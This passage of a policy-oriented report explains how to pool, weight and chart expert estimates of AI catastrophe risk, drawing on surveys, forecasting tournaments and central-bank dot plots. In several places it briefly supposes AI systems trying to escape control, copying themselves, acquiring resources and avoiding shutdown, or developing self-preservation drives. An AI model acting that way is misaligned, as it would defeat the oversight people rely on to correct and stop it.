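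The geometric mean is also more consistent when new evidence arrives. If a discovery leads all ten experts to double their odds of a catastrophe, the geometric mean rises to 6.6% whether the analyst doubles the odds before or after pooling the answers. The mean rises to 22.2% if the analyst doubles the odds first, but to 28.7% if the analyst pools first.

There is some evidence that the geometric mean of the odds is also more accurate. In a 2014 paper, "Combining Multiple Probability Predictions Using a Simple Logit Model", Ville Satopää and five colleagues pooled the answers of about 1,300 forecasters to 69 questions on world politics. The geometric mean of the odds beat both the mean and the median. It also beat both on about 850 resolved questions from the forecasting website Metaculus, but by small margins. The average squared error was 0.116 for the geometric mean, 0.121 for the median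 and 0.122 for the mean. Giving more weight to recent forecasts helped more than changing the formula did.

These tests are of little use for forecasts of extinction. If an event does not happen, a forecast of 3% has a squared error of 0.0009 and a forecast of 0.1% has practically none, so hundreds of questions could be resolved without showing which forecast was better. Yet a government might spend thirty times as much on prevention at 3% as at 0.1%.

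Satopää and colleagues got their best results by also extremising the pooled forecast, which means pushing it towards 0% or 100% by raising the pooled odds to a power greater than one. The reasoning is that if people each hold a different clue pointing the same way, the clues together make a stronger case than any one alone. For the ten experts here, a power of 1.5 lowers the pooled estimate from 3.4% to 0.7%. A power of 2.5 lowers it to 0.02%, below all ten experts' answers. On the Metaculus questions, a power of 2.5 made the forecasts worse by a measure that penalises confident mistakes. AI experts mostly read the same papers and argue about the same evidence, so extremising their answers would be hard to justify.

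### Weighting experts by their answers to test questions

All three formulas give every expert equal weight. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who works on risk analysis, developed a method that weights experts by how well they answer test questions from their own field. The analyst knows the answers to these questions, or soon will. For each quantity, experts give a best guess and a range that they think has a 90% chance of containing the true value. They get one score for how close they come to having 90% of the true values fall inside their ranges, and another for how narrow the ranges are. Each expert's weight is the product of the two scores.

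Analysts have used the method to study sheep scab, air traffic controllers' mistakes and the spread of Asian carp in Lake Erie, and they used it throughout the long volcanic eruption on Montserrat. *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) reviewed 49 studies with 516 experts. Only 133 of the experts gave ranges that passed a standard statistical test of accuracy, which is a reason to worry about giving all experts the same weight.

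Critics have questioned the evidence that weighting helps. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that an early comparison used the same questions to set the weights and to judge the result, which favours Cooke's method. To deal with this, Cooke and his co-authors used about 80% of the questions in each study to set the weights and the rest to score the result. The weighted combination still beat equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies.

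They also tested whether the best experts had just been lucky, by shuffling the answers within each panel to create imaginary experts. The real panel's average accuracy beat 95% of its shuffled versions in 20 of the studies, when luck alone should have produced that result in two or three. Cooke has an interest in the outcome, but this is strong evidence that some experts are better than others.

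The weights can be unstable. In a 2018 study of melting ice sheets, with 20 experts and 16 test questions, the weights of seven experts ranged from zero to 100% depending on which questions the analysts used. Cooke and colleagues accept that their tests support the method in general but not any particular set of weights.

For AI catastrophe, it is hard to find suitable questions for weighting the experts. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) recommends questions from the same field as the main question, preferably about things that have not happened yet. Analysts could ask about next year's AI test scores or electricity use. But in the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-range questions was almost uncorrelated with views on long-term risk, so weights based on such questions would probably not change the pooled figure much.

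Testing experts' forecasts of catastrophe directly would take many comparable situations, and so far there have been none. If an expert puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% in each situation, 29 situations would have to pass without a catastrophe before a conventional statistical test rejected that figure. If the expert says 1%, it would take 299.

A more promising approach is to break the catastrophe into steps, as nuclear engineers have done since the 1970s, and to test experts on the early steps. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reviews such methods, following a workshop with 22 experts. It still lists how to question experts and how to validate the models among the field's open problems.

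### Whether to combine experts at all

Sometimes no formula can give the right answer, because the estimates alone don't contain enough information. Suppose three players are each dealt one card from a jack, a queen and a king. Two of them look at their own cards, and each says there is a 50% chance that the third player has the king. The mean, the median and the geometric mean are all 50%. But a player holding the king would have said 0%, so neither of them has it and the third player must. An analyst can work this out only by knowing how the two players reached their answers.

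The engineer Granger Morgan, who has spent decades interviewing experts for policy studies, thinks it is generally better not to combine their judgments. In *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, slides based partly on his 2014 paper on the subject, he warns that if experts rely on very different models of the science, the combined result "may not adequately represent anyone's judgment". Keith (1996) made a similar case to climate researchers in *When is it appropriate to combine expert judgments?* On this view, when ten experts disagree about how AI works, some of them have the wrong model, and the number who hold a model is a poor guide to whether it is right. Their answers therefore can't be treated as ten measurements of the same thing, each with some error.

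The way Morgan chooses experts makes averaging even harder to defend. He wants a group that covers every major school of thought, not the representative sample a pollster would want. A school with two members might get one seat, the same as a school with two thousand. The panel's mean would therefore depend mainly on how the organiser divided the field into schools.

Morgan objects most firmly to combining experts' answers before putting them into a model that does more than add them up. Suppose two experts estimate the probability that an AI system will try to escape control, and the probability that it would succeed if it tried. The first says 90% and 10%, and the second says 10% and 90%. Multiplying the two probabilities gives an overall risk of 9% for each expert. If an analyst first averages their answers to each step, both averages are 50% and the overall risk is 25%, nearly three times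 either expert's figure. Analysts who model AI risk in steps can avoid this by running the model separately for each expert.

The standard objection to giving ministers no summary figure is that a minister who receives ten figures must still fund the safety measure or refuse. If she refuses, she is acting as if the probability were below 5%, even if she has never thought of a number. She will have combined the experts' figures informally, perhaps by trusting the most confident expert or the last one she met, and nobody will be able to check how. With a formula, other people can at least see the weights and argue about them.

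Both sides have a point, and the example of the ten experts suggests a way to meet most of their concerns. By the experts' estimates, the measure would save between 0.02 and 16 units. If it cost 0.01, all ten would support it, and if it cost 20, all ten would oppose it. The minister doesn't need a combined figure in either case. An official can therefore work out the decision separately for each expert, and combine their answers only if the estimates lead to different decisions. The official would be wise to choose the formula for combining them before seeing any answers, since anyone who chooses it afterwards can also pick the result.

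### The 2023 survey of AI researchers

The median that officials are most likely to see comes from a survey that the research group AI Impacts ran in October 2023. The researchers emailed about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022 and received 2,778 responses (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). They randomly gave participants one of three questions about extinction to see how much the wording mattered.

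| What might cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | Answers | Median | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The medians in the first two rows cannot both be right. The second is twice as high as the first, but losing control of AI is only one of the ways in which AI advances could lead to extinction, so it should be no more likely than all of them together. No individual contradicted themselves, because each person saw only one version of the question. Naming a specific cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine.

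The mean was lower on a fourth question. Researchers had to assume that AI will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, then divide 100% among five outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad. They gave "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example, a median of 5% and a mean of 9%. If anything, the assumption should have made the answers higher. Having to leave room for the good outcomes may have made people more careful.

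The same researchers' answers produced medians from 5% to 10% and means from 9% to 19.4%. All of the means are high enough to justify the imaginary safety measure. The 5% medians are exactly at the break-even point, so different wording is enough to change the decision. The share of researchers who gave at least 10% might be a more stable way to report the survey, as it was between 38% and 51% across the four questions.

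Because the sample is large (1,321 answers), the margin of sampling error on the 16.2% mean is only about 1.2 percentage points. That margin measures how precisely the researchers estimated the average answer of people like those who replied, not how far those people disagree. A reader who sees "16.2%, plus or minus 1.2" could easily think that they hardly disagree at all.

Critics have concentrated on the response rate of 15%. If researchers who worry about AI were more likely to reply, the figures will be too high. Grace and colleagues tried to prevent this by keeping the invitation vague about the subject and offering $50 for taking part. They also note that a response rate of around 10% is normal for surveys sent to so many people. AI Impacts' October 2025 reply to critics, *FAQ*, compares the survey with a larger one of AI researchers, which had a response rate of 4%. Neither comparison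 shows that those who replied were typical, and AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that authors with more than 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to take part as the average person contacted.

For the true mean of everyone contacted to be below 5%, the 85% who didn't reply would have to average less than about 3%, compared with the respondents' 16.2%. A difference that large seems unlikely, though nobody can rule it out. The median is more sensitive to non-response bias. Half the respondents gave 5% or less, so if those who didn't reply were even slightly more sceptical, the true median would be below 5%.

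A higher response rate would not have made the answers more carefully considered. Morgan interviews his experts in person and questions their answers. In his teaching example, a colleague says the drive to the airport takes at most 45 minutes, remembers after one question that it once took 60, and settles on 65. Nobody questioned the AI researchers this way. Grace and colleagues warn that their participants are experts in AI and have no special skill at forecasting.

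At least one of the respondents' other forecasts was far too slow. The survey's combined estimate was that AI would need 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, but OpenAI published a solution in September 2026, less than three years after the survey. The estimates of extinction may also have changed a good deal since the survey, in either direction.

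AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024. In the forum post *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, AlexChalk (2025) asked for something more recent, and Grace replied in July 2025 that the new results "should be out soon". In January 2026, the newest post on the AI Impacts blog was the reply to critics. An official should look for the newer results before quoting the 5%. If they aren't available, the official should present the 5% as what AI researchers thought in October 2023, with the mean and the full question beside it.

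## Showing officials the full distribution of answers

An official who would rather not choose a formula can show the minister all the answers. The ten experts' median answer was 3%, but ten answers between 2% and 4% could have the same median. The full list shows that half of the experts put the risk at 1% or less and two put it at 50% or more.

One way to present the list is to count how many experts gave at least a certain probability:

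| Chance of catastrophe | Experts who put it at least this high |
| --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 10 of 10 |
| 1% | 7 of 10 |
| 5% | 5 of 10 |
| 10% | 4 of 10 |
| 50% | 2 of 10 |

A minister can use this table before deciding how much risk to tolerate, which helps in Britain because the government has set no threshold. If she settles on 10%, four of the ten experts are at or above it, and at 1%, seven are. She can also see how large the worried minority is and how worried its members are. The table shows less clearly whether the experts form one cluster or two. A chart is the usual way to show that, but charts of the same answers can look surprisingly different.

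### The choice of scale

Here are the ten answers on two scales, with a dot for each expert.

| Equal steps | Experts | Tenfold steps | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% to under 20% | ●●●●●●● | 0.1% to under 1% | ●●● |
| 20% to under 40% | ● | 1% to under 10% | ●●● |
| 40% to under 60% | ● | 10% to 100% | ●●●● |
| 60% to under 80% | | | |
| 80% to 100% | ● | | |

On the left, the panel looks like a tight group of sceptics with three outliers, while on the right the same people are spread almost evenly. Both versions are accurate, so whether there is one cluster or two may depend on the choice of scale.

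An ordinary scale with equal steps crowds the low answers together. On an axis 10 centimetres long, all five answers of 1% or less fit into the first millimetre. The 2022 tournament's medians for extinction by 2100, 0.38% for superforecasters and 3% for AI experts, would be less than 3 millimetres apart, and a minister might conclude that the two groups barely disagreed, even though they had argued for four months.

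A logarithmic scale, on which each step multiplies the probability by ten, has the opposite fault. If the same axis runs from 0.01% to 100%, the gap between 0.1% and 1% is 2.5 centimetres wide, and the gap between 10% and 80% is only 2.3. The first pair of experts appear to disagree more, although the second pair's difference matters far more to anyone working out expected losses. A logarithmic scale also cannot show zero, which some researchers gave in the 2023 survey. An official should give those answers a separate column, since leaving them out would make the field look more worried than it is.

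The ordinary scale is better for a decision such as the imaginary safety measure, where the expected saving rises in proportion to the probability. The logarithmic scale suits comparisons of very small risks. If there is room, printing both is safest, with the numbers beside the dots.

### Dots, bars and missing tails

Dots work well for a few dozen people. With 1,321 answers they would overlap too much to read, and an official would have to group the answers into bars. The height of each bar would then depend on where it starts and stops, especially because people like round numbers. All four versions of the extinction question in the 2023 survey had a median of exactly 5% or 10%, which suggests that many researchers chose those values. In the ten-expert panel, four people gave answers of 10% or more, but only three gave answers of more than 10%. In a survey with hundreds of answers at exactly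 10%, the choice between "10% or more" and "more than 10%" could change the headline figure a lot. Bars that begin and end between the popular numbers, for example at 7% and 15%, avoid the problem.

Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin argued in a 1999 paper, "Fifty-Fifty = 50%?", that some people who answer 50% mean only that they have no idea. A column of dots at 50% may therefore include both people who have thought hard about the risk and people who have no estimate. The two groups look the same on a chart, but a follow-up question would separate them.

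Charts that show a range instead of every answer usually cut off the ends. A standard box plot draws a box around the middle half of the answers, which for the ten experts runs from 0.5% to 20%. If the official prints only the box, the chart omits the experts at 50% and 80%. Reporting the middle 90%, as Kauk did for the 2023 survey, includes more answers but still leaves out up to 66 researchers at the top.

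### One row for each expert

A chart with one dot for each expert's best estimate shows disagreement but not how unsure each expert is. *Subjective judgements by climate experts* (Morgan and Keith, 1995) shows both. Granger Morgan and David Keith, whose objections to averaging experts appeared earlier, interviewed 16 leading American climate scientists separately, for several hours each. One question was about climate sensitivity, which is how much the world would eventually warm if the carbon dioxide in the air doubled. They asked for the highest and lowest plausible values before the middle ones, because people who start with a best guess tend to stay too close to it.

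Each scientist has a row in the resulting chart. A line runs from the lowest to the highest warming the scientist thought possible, a box covers the middle half of the probability, and dots mark the mean and median. Fifteen of the rows overlap a good deal. The sixteenth scientist was very sure that warming would be less than one degree.

An average would have almost hidden that person's answer, since an answer two degrees below everyone else's lowers the mean of 16 people by only an eighth of a degree. Morgan and Keith did not average the answers, because they thought the scientists were working from different ideas of how the climate behaves. A reader can immediately see on the chart that one respected scientist has a different idea, and can ask what it is. The 16 scientists disagreed more on several other quantities than the consensus reports of the time suggested.

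The same design would help with AI. Suppose two experts estimate the risk of catastrophe at 1% and 20%:

| | First expert | Second expert |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Narrow ranges | 1% (0.5–2%) | 20% (15–25%) |
| Wide ranges | 1% (0.1–25%) | 20% (0.5–50%) |

When two experts give different best estimates with narrow ranges, each thinks the other is wrong. If their ranges are wide, each accepts that the other could be right, and new evidence might bring them together quite easily. A chart showing only their best estimates would look the same in both cases.

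The climate chart is difficult to copy, though. A range of temperatures has an obvious meaning because the world will warm by some amount. But a catastrophe either happens or doesn't, so an expert who says 10% has already expressed her uncertainty about it. A range around the 10% has to mean something else, and each expert will interpret it differently unless the question defines it. One workable definition is the range in which she expects her own estimate to lie after another year of research. Researchers could check this by asking her again a year later.

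*Do probabilistic expert elicitations capture scientists' uncertainty* (Millner, Calel and colleagues) questions whether an expert's knowledge can be expressed as probabilities at all. An expert who cannot choose between 1% and 30% will still write down a number if the form requires one. Adding a box marked "I can't give a figure" and printing the count beside the chart would at least show the minister how many experts felt unable to give one.

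### The Federal Reserve's dots

Since 2012, the US Federal Reserve has published a "dot plot" four times a year that shows, without names, where each of its policymakers expects short-term interest rates to go. In June 2026 the rate was between 3.5% and 3.75%. According to a count by investingLive (2026), one policymaker expected a cut by the end of the year and eight expected no change. Three expected one quarter-point rise, five expected two rises and one expected three rises.

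The median was 3.8%, a level that no committee member had forecast. Each dot marks the middle of a quarter-point band, so "no change" is 3.625% and "one rise" is 3.875%, and with 18 dots the median fell halfway between the two. The new chairman, Kevin Warsh, declined to submit a 19th dot (Saphir, 2026, *Fed chief Warsh skips rate-path ‘dot,’ launches communications review*). If he had forecast no change or a cut, the median would have been 3.6%, and if he had forecast a rise, it would have been at least 3.9%. Readers can see from the dots, but not from the median alone, how evenly the committee was split.

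Although the dots carry no names, observers can sometimes guess whose they are. When the chart came out with one dot missing, Reuters immediately suggested that it was Warsh's, in a story carried by the Miami Herald (2026), and investingLive attached a policymaker's name to the lowest dot in the March chart. A panel of AI experts would have the same problem, because readers could easily identify someone who has publicly put the risk at 50%, as Geoffrey Irving has.

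Critics of the dot plot make three complaints that also apply to AI. According to *Warsh's Communications Dilemma* (Money and Banking, 2026), former Fed chairman Ben Bernanke thinks people confuse the individual forecasts with guidance from the committee as a whole. A minister could make the same mistake by treating the middle of the dots as the experts' collective conclusion.

In the same commentary, the economists Stephen Cecchetti and Kermit Schoenholtz object that the dots show conclusions without reasons. A policymaker with a high dot might expect more inflation than colleagues, or expect the same inflation but want to respond more forcefully. Cecchetti and Schoenholtz want the Fed to print each person's forecasts of inflation, unemployment and growth next to that person's dot. The Fed already collects this information but doesn't release it for five years.

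For AI, the equivalent would be to print each expert's main assumptions beside the estimate. One expert might be sure that AI will surpass people this century and give a 10% chance of catastrophe if it does. Another might see only a 20% chance that AI will surpass people this century, but a 50% chance of catastrophe if it does. Both would answer 10%, and their dots would overlap. Yet news of a breakthrough in AI should hardly change the first expert's estimate and could raise the second's to as much as 50%.

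The third complaint is that policymakers, as Warsh told senators, "hold on to those forecasts longer than they should" once the Fed has published them (Fortune, 2026). Readers may do the same. Engstrom (2026), in *Anchored to the Dot Plot*, found that the projections had smaller errors than surveys of private forecasters at many horizons, but that they can go stale in the three months between updates. AI surveys are published much less often, and the field changes faster than interest rates do, so the survey date belongs in the chart's title.

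Hoffman (2026), in *The Fed’s forecasts keep missing, so it may stop making them*, considers the dot plot more trouble than it is worth. Cecchetti and Schoenholtz reply that without it people would still guess what policymakers will do, but from worse evidence. Warsh has started a review, but the Federal Reserve (2026) published projections again in September. An important limit of the comparison with AI is that the Fed's policymakers help set the rate they forecast.

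Each dot on the Fed's chart is partly a statement of intent, because the officials who forecast interest rates also help set them. This gives investors a reason to study the dots even when the forecasts are poor. Most AI experts have no such control over whether a catastrophe happens, so the value of their forecasts depends entirely on the reasoning behind them.

### The Bank of England's named votes

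When the Bank of England announces an interest rate decision, it also publishes how each of the nine members of its Monetary Policy Committee voted, by name. In November 2025, for example, five members voted to keep the rate at 4% and four voted to cut it to 3.75%. That month the Bank also began to publish a short statement from each member, so readers could see who disagreed and why.

A vote, unlike a dot, doesn't distinguish a member who almost voted for a cut from one who never considered it. Asking experts whether the risk from AI is above 5% would similarly put someone at 6% on the same side as someone at 80%.

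An AI panel could publish both numbers, as the Fed does, and reasons, as the Bank does. Deciding whether to attach names is harder, because employees of AI companies may be less frank if their managers can look up their answers, and people who have defended a figure in public may be slower to change it. Morgan and Keith compromised by listing the 16 scientists who took part but identifying the rows only by number. This keeps individual answers reasonably anonymous unless a participant's views are already well known.

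### The UN's survey of concern

A UN advisory body included a full distribution of expert answers in a government-facing assessment of AI, the United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024). The survey behind it ran for two weeks in May 2024 and drew answers from 348 experts in 68 countries. It asked how concerned they were that harms from AI would become "substantially more serious and/or widespread" within 18 months, in each of 14 areas. The chart has a bar for each area, divided into five levels of concern. Two of the bars contain these percentages, which leave out people who gave no opinion:

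| Area | Very concerned | Concerned | Somewhat | Slightly | Not concerned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Damage to information integrity | 51% | 27% | 15% | 4% | 2% |
| Unintended autonomous actions, such as loss of human control | 16% | 26% | 26% | 18% | 14% |

On a scale from 1 to 5, the second row averages about 3.1, or "somewhat concerned". Only a quarter of the experts chose that answer, while about four in ten were more worried and about three in ten were less worried. An official could not have guessed this split from the average.

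The averages in the UN's annex show a regional difference that the main chart does not. Experts from outside the Western group of countries averaged 3.28 on unintended autonomous actions, compared with 2.95 for those inside it. The sample was split almost equally between the two groups, so a survey with a larger share of Western respondents would probably have shown less concern.

An official could easily misuse the second row as an estimate of existential risk. The question covered only the 18 months to November 2025, so an expert who expects AI to escape human control in 2035 could truthfully have answered "not concerned". Concern also mixes how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. The experts came from the networks of the advisory body and the UN's technology office, and from the first respondents' recommendations, so the percentages describe this group and not AI experts in general.

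### MIT's averaged curves

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 risks between September and November 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, published by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). For each risk, experts estimated the probability of five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic, by dividing 100 percentage points among them. "Catastrophic" harm could be much less severe than human extinction. Examples were more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, and the global collapse of democracy.

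Experts did this twice, first assuming that governments and organisations add no new measures against AI risks, and then assuming "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts. The mean probabilities of catastrophic harm included:

| Risk | No new measures | Pragmatic measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
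| Competition between AI developers | 17% | 7% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | about 17% | 9% |

Asking about two policies improves on most surveys. It accounts for experts who give a low figure only because they expect strict regulation, and it shows ministers that the surveyed experts think action would help. However, Saeri and colleagues described the measures only briefly, and they accept that experts may have pictured different policies. To see how widely experts share this optimism, an official could draw a line between each person's two answers. The lines might all slope gently down, or a few might fall steeply while the rest stay flat, which would mean that only a few experts expect the measures to help.

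The published chart cannot show this because it contains one averaged curve for each risk and scenario. Each curve combines every expert's own uncertainty with the disagreement between experts, but a hurried reader could take its height to mean the number of experts who expect each level of harm. An averaged 20% chance of catastrophe could come from a united panel or a split one, like the two imaginary panels described earlier. Saeri and colleagues report that experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophic outcomes, so the averages hide the most disagreement about the outcomes that ministers care about most.

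The headline finding in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary for the public, has the same weakness. It counts 18 of the 24 risks as having at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes, based on the experts' mean answers. The ten experts in the earlier example have a mean of 16.8%, so their risk would be counted too, although six of them put it below 10%. During the study, the experts saw histograms of one another's answers. The data are public, so an official could produce the same histograms for a minister.

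### Counting heads

The main objection to showing distributions is that a row of dots, one per expert, looks like a vote, and a minister may be tempted to side with the majority. The majority view may be a poor guide because the experts are not a random sample and many of them rely on the same evidence.

Answers from an unrepresentative panel can show that some experts hold a view, but not how common it is among experts. If a chart shows a qualified expert at 80%, at least one qualified expert holds that view, however the organisers found their panel. On the version of the 2023 question that produced the lowest figure, 38% of the AI researchers who replied gave a probability of at least 10%, but only about 15% of those contacted had replied. If all the others would have answered below 10%, the share among everyone contacted was about 6%. If they would all have answered 10% or more, it was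 about 91%. Neither extreme is likely, but the answers alone cannot narrow the range.

In MIT's study, 163 of the 826 people whose invitations the researchers could track completed the survey, and others volunteered. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people judged each one. Using the same chart format for all 24 risks would make the smallest panel's ratings look as reliable as the largest panel's.

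Shared sources reduce the value of a large panel even if the sample is perfect. If n experts are equally reliable and the correlation between their errors is r, the average of their answers is as accurate as that of n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r) independent experts. With a correlation of 0.5, ten experts are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones, and a hundred to just under two. Nobody knows the correlation for forecasts of AI catastrophe, but it is unlikely to be low when experts share so many sources. Experts in MIT's study also saw each other's answers before revising their own.

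These problems affect a median just as much, and a chart at least lets the minister see that the result depends on a particular set of people. But a hundred dots look more scientific than a sentence. The official should therefore print the limits on the chart itself, so that they stay with it when someone copies it into other slides. A title such as "Answers from 30 volunteers, October 2022" is better than "What AI experts think". Groups recruited in different ways should have separate rows. For a panel picked to cover every school of thought, as Morgan recommends, the official should leave out percentages.

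Marking which experts rely on the same argument would also help. If six of ten answers depend on the belief that AI companies will notice dangerous behaviour in time, the minister can check that one belief, and all six answers should change if it is wrong.

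## Describing named camps and the questions that divide them

Experts who rely on the same argument belong together in a briefing, even if their risk estimates differ. An official can build the whole briefing around these camps, with an entry for each that gives its name, members, reasons and estimate of the risk. The entry also lists the camp's cruxes, so that a minister knows what would change its members' minds. For example, if one camp would become ten times as worried on learning that AI systems can copy themselves and avoid shutdown, the minister can ask the AI Security Institute to test whether they can.

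Two assessments written for governments have come close to this format. Annex A described two broad views on whether existing designs would lead to AGI, and the January 2025 International AI Safety Report sorted opinion on loss of control into three groups. But neither named the people who held each view.

### Whether the camps exist

Sorting experts into camps only makes sense if those who share one belief tend to share others. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field tested this by asking 111 AI experts how much they agreed with nine statements. Those who agreed that future AI systems will be "tools without their own goals or drives" also tended to think that people can always switch off a system that misbehaves, and that others exaggerate the risk of catastrophe. Those who expected advanced systems to develop a drive for self-preservation tended to think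 that technical researchers should worry about catastrophic risks. Field calls the two outlooks "AI as controllable tool" and "AI as uncontrollable agent".

The survey shows that these beliefs are connected, but not that experts fall into two groups. Field's chart links two statements if the correlation between them is at least 0.25, and at that level one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. Correlations like these would also appear if experts were spread evenly along a line from relaxed to worried. Field doesn't report how many people belong to each camp, but 43% thought catastrophic risks were "generally overstated" and 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about them. If the same people answered both questions, at least 20% agreed with a statement from each camp.

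Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and about 10% replied. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics. Only about ten were safety researchers, and most of those came from the fellowship programme that also funded the survey. Field accepts that people already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to take part.

The least worried respondents tended to know the least about safety research. Field asked how well respondents knew terms such as "scalable oversight" (ways for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves). Among those who knew that term well or fairly well, 15% thought that we can always just turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that some scepticism comes more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

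The evidence for that explanation is limited, and a minister who accepted it might conclude that the sceptics only need to read more. About 25 people knew the term, so the 15% is roughly four respondents. Causation could also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. When Field gave respondents a short passage to read, in most cases a warning about advanced technology, their views hardly changed, though five minutes of reading is a weak test.

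### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a much stronger test in April and May 2023, in the project that left concerned and sceptical forecasters about 20 percentage points apart. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes what the participants did. The 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the 2022 tournament. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other specialists.

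The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics read material that people worried about AI had recommended, and most of them attended question sessions with specialists. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, in which each had to summarise the other's view. By the end, each group could list the other's best arguments in much the same terms the other group used.

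Yet the sceptics' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 (extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years) only moved from 0.10% to 0.12%, so unfamiliarity with the arguments can't explain their scepticism. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, three of them because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4.

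Researchers in other fields have had similar experiences. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had worked with their opponents. About 34% reported that one or both sides had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change, and 41% gave more complicated answers.

### How little each crux explained

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes and turned a few dozen into forecasting questions about events that might happen by 2030. Participants estimated how likely each event was and how high they would put the risk of catastrophe if it happened. The table gives the median estimates for five of the events. Before considering any of these events, the median sceptic put the risk at 0.1% and the median concerned participant put it at 25%.

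| Event by 2030 | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: risk if it happens | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: risk if it happens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 1% | 1% | 25% | 25% |
| At least three of five named safety researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 3% | 0.1% | 20% | 6% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 5% | 1% | 30% | 28% |
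| Two major powers fight a declared war for at least a year | 2% | 0.2% | 11.5% | 40% |
| AI solves one of a list of famous mathematical problems | 20% | 0.12% | 10% | 20% |

The question in the first row narrowed the gap between the groups the most, but only by about 5%. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with one pair, a sceptic at 0.2% and a concerned participant at 22.9%. If evaluators find the dangerous abilities, the gap between these two will grow to about 30 points, because the concerned participant will become more worried. If evaluators don't find them, the gap will shrink to about 19 points. The sceptic thought there was a 15% chance that evaluators would find the abilities, and the concerned participant thought there was a 31.5% chance. Taking the geometric mean of the odds gives a combined probability of about 22%. Weighted by that probability, the expected gap is just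 under 22 points, about one point less than before.

Most of the expected convergence therefore comes from the concerned group becoming less worried if nothing alarming has happened by 2030. Several popular subjects of debate were not useful cruxes. Learning whether the US economy grows by 4% a year, or whether the US government requires companies to test AI systems before release, would not change the typical estimate in either group.

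The most informative question for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If leading safety researchers were far less worried, the concerned group would be too, but the median sceptic's view would not change. Before bringing in a respected outsider to settle the matter, an official should check which camp respects that person.

OpenAI's solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026 appears to have already met the condition in the last row. Both groups had thought this unlikely, but their 2023 answers imply that it should barely change either group's estimate of the risk. Without those answers, an official might have presented the news as a victory for the concerned camp.

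These answers are fragile, because participants spent about ten minutes on most of the questions. The organisers asked twice about a pair of AI disasters, the second worse than the first. When the concerned group answered quickly, their median estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe if both disasters happened was 37%. When they had about an hour to think, it was 17%. Members of the same camp can also draw opposite conclusions from one event. If the world economy grew by more than 15% in a single year before 2070, five of the concerned participants would be more worried and six would be less worried. An official listing a crux should therefore say how many people it would move in each direction.

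### Where the two groups agree

The groups were much closer when Rosenberg and colleagues asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of bad outcomes. These included extinction, the loss of half the world's population and a severe fall in human well-being. The median probabilities that AI would cause at least one of them were:

| Period | Sceptics | Concerned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
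| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Not in the next thousand years | 70% | 60% |

The columns don't add up to exactly 100% because each figure is a separate median. Both groups also thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work. But the median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics.

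Nobody has a record of forecasting over a thousand years, so the figures themselves deserve little trust. The pattern is more useful because it suggests that much of the dispute is about how soon trouble would come. Someone who expects it in the 2300s and someone who expects it in the 2040s could both support research that takes decades to produce results, but they would disagree about a costly measure to slow AI down now.

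### Two positions in public

The participants in that project were anonymous, so officials could not question them. Two well-known positions, both published in April 2025, have named authors. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in "AI as Normal Technology" that AI will change society gradually, as electricity and the internet did. Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, describe in "AI 2027" how AI might automate its own development and soon surpass people at everything.

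Not every camp gives an estimate of the risk. Kokotajlo told the *New York Times* in 2024 that there was a 70% chance of AI destroying or catastrophically harming humanity. Narayanan and Kapoor argued the same year that such probabilities are too unreliable to guide policy. The entry for their camp should say that they decline to give a figure, since readers could mistake a blank for zero.

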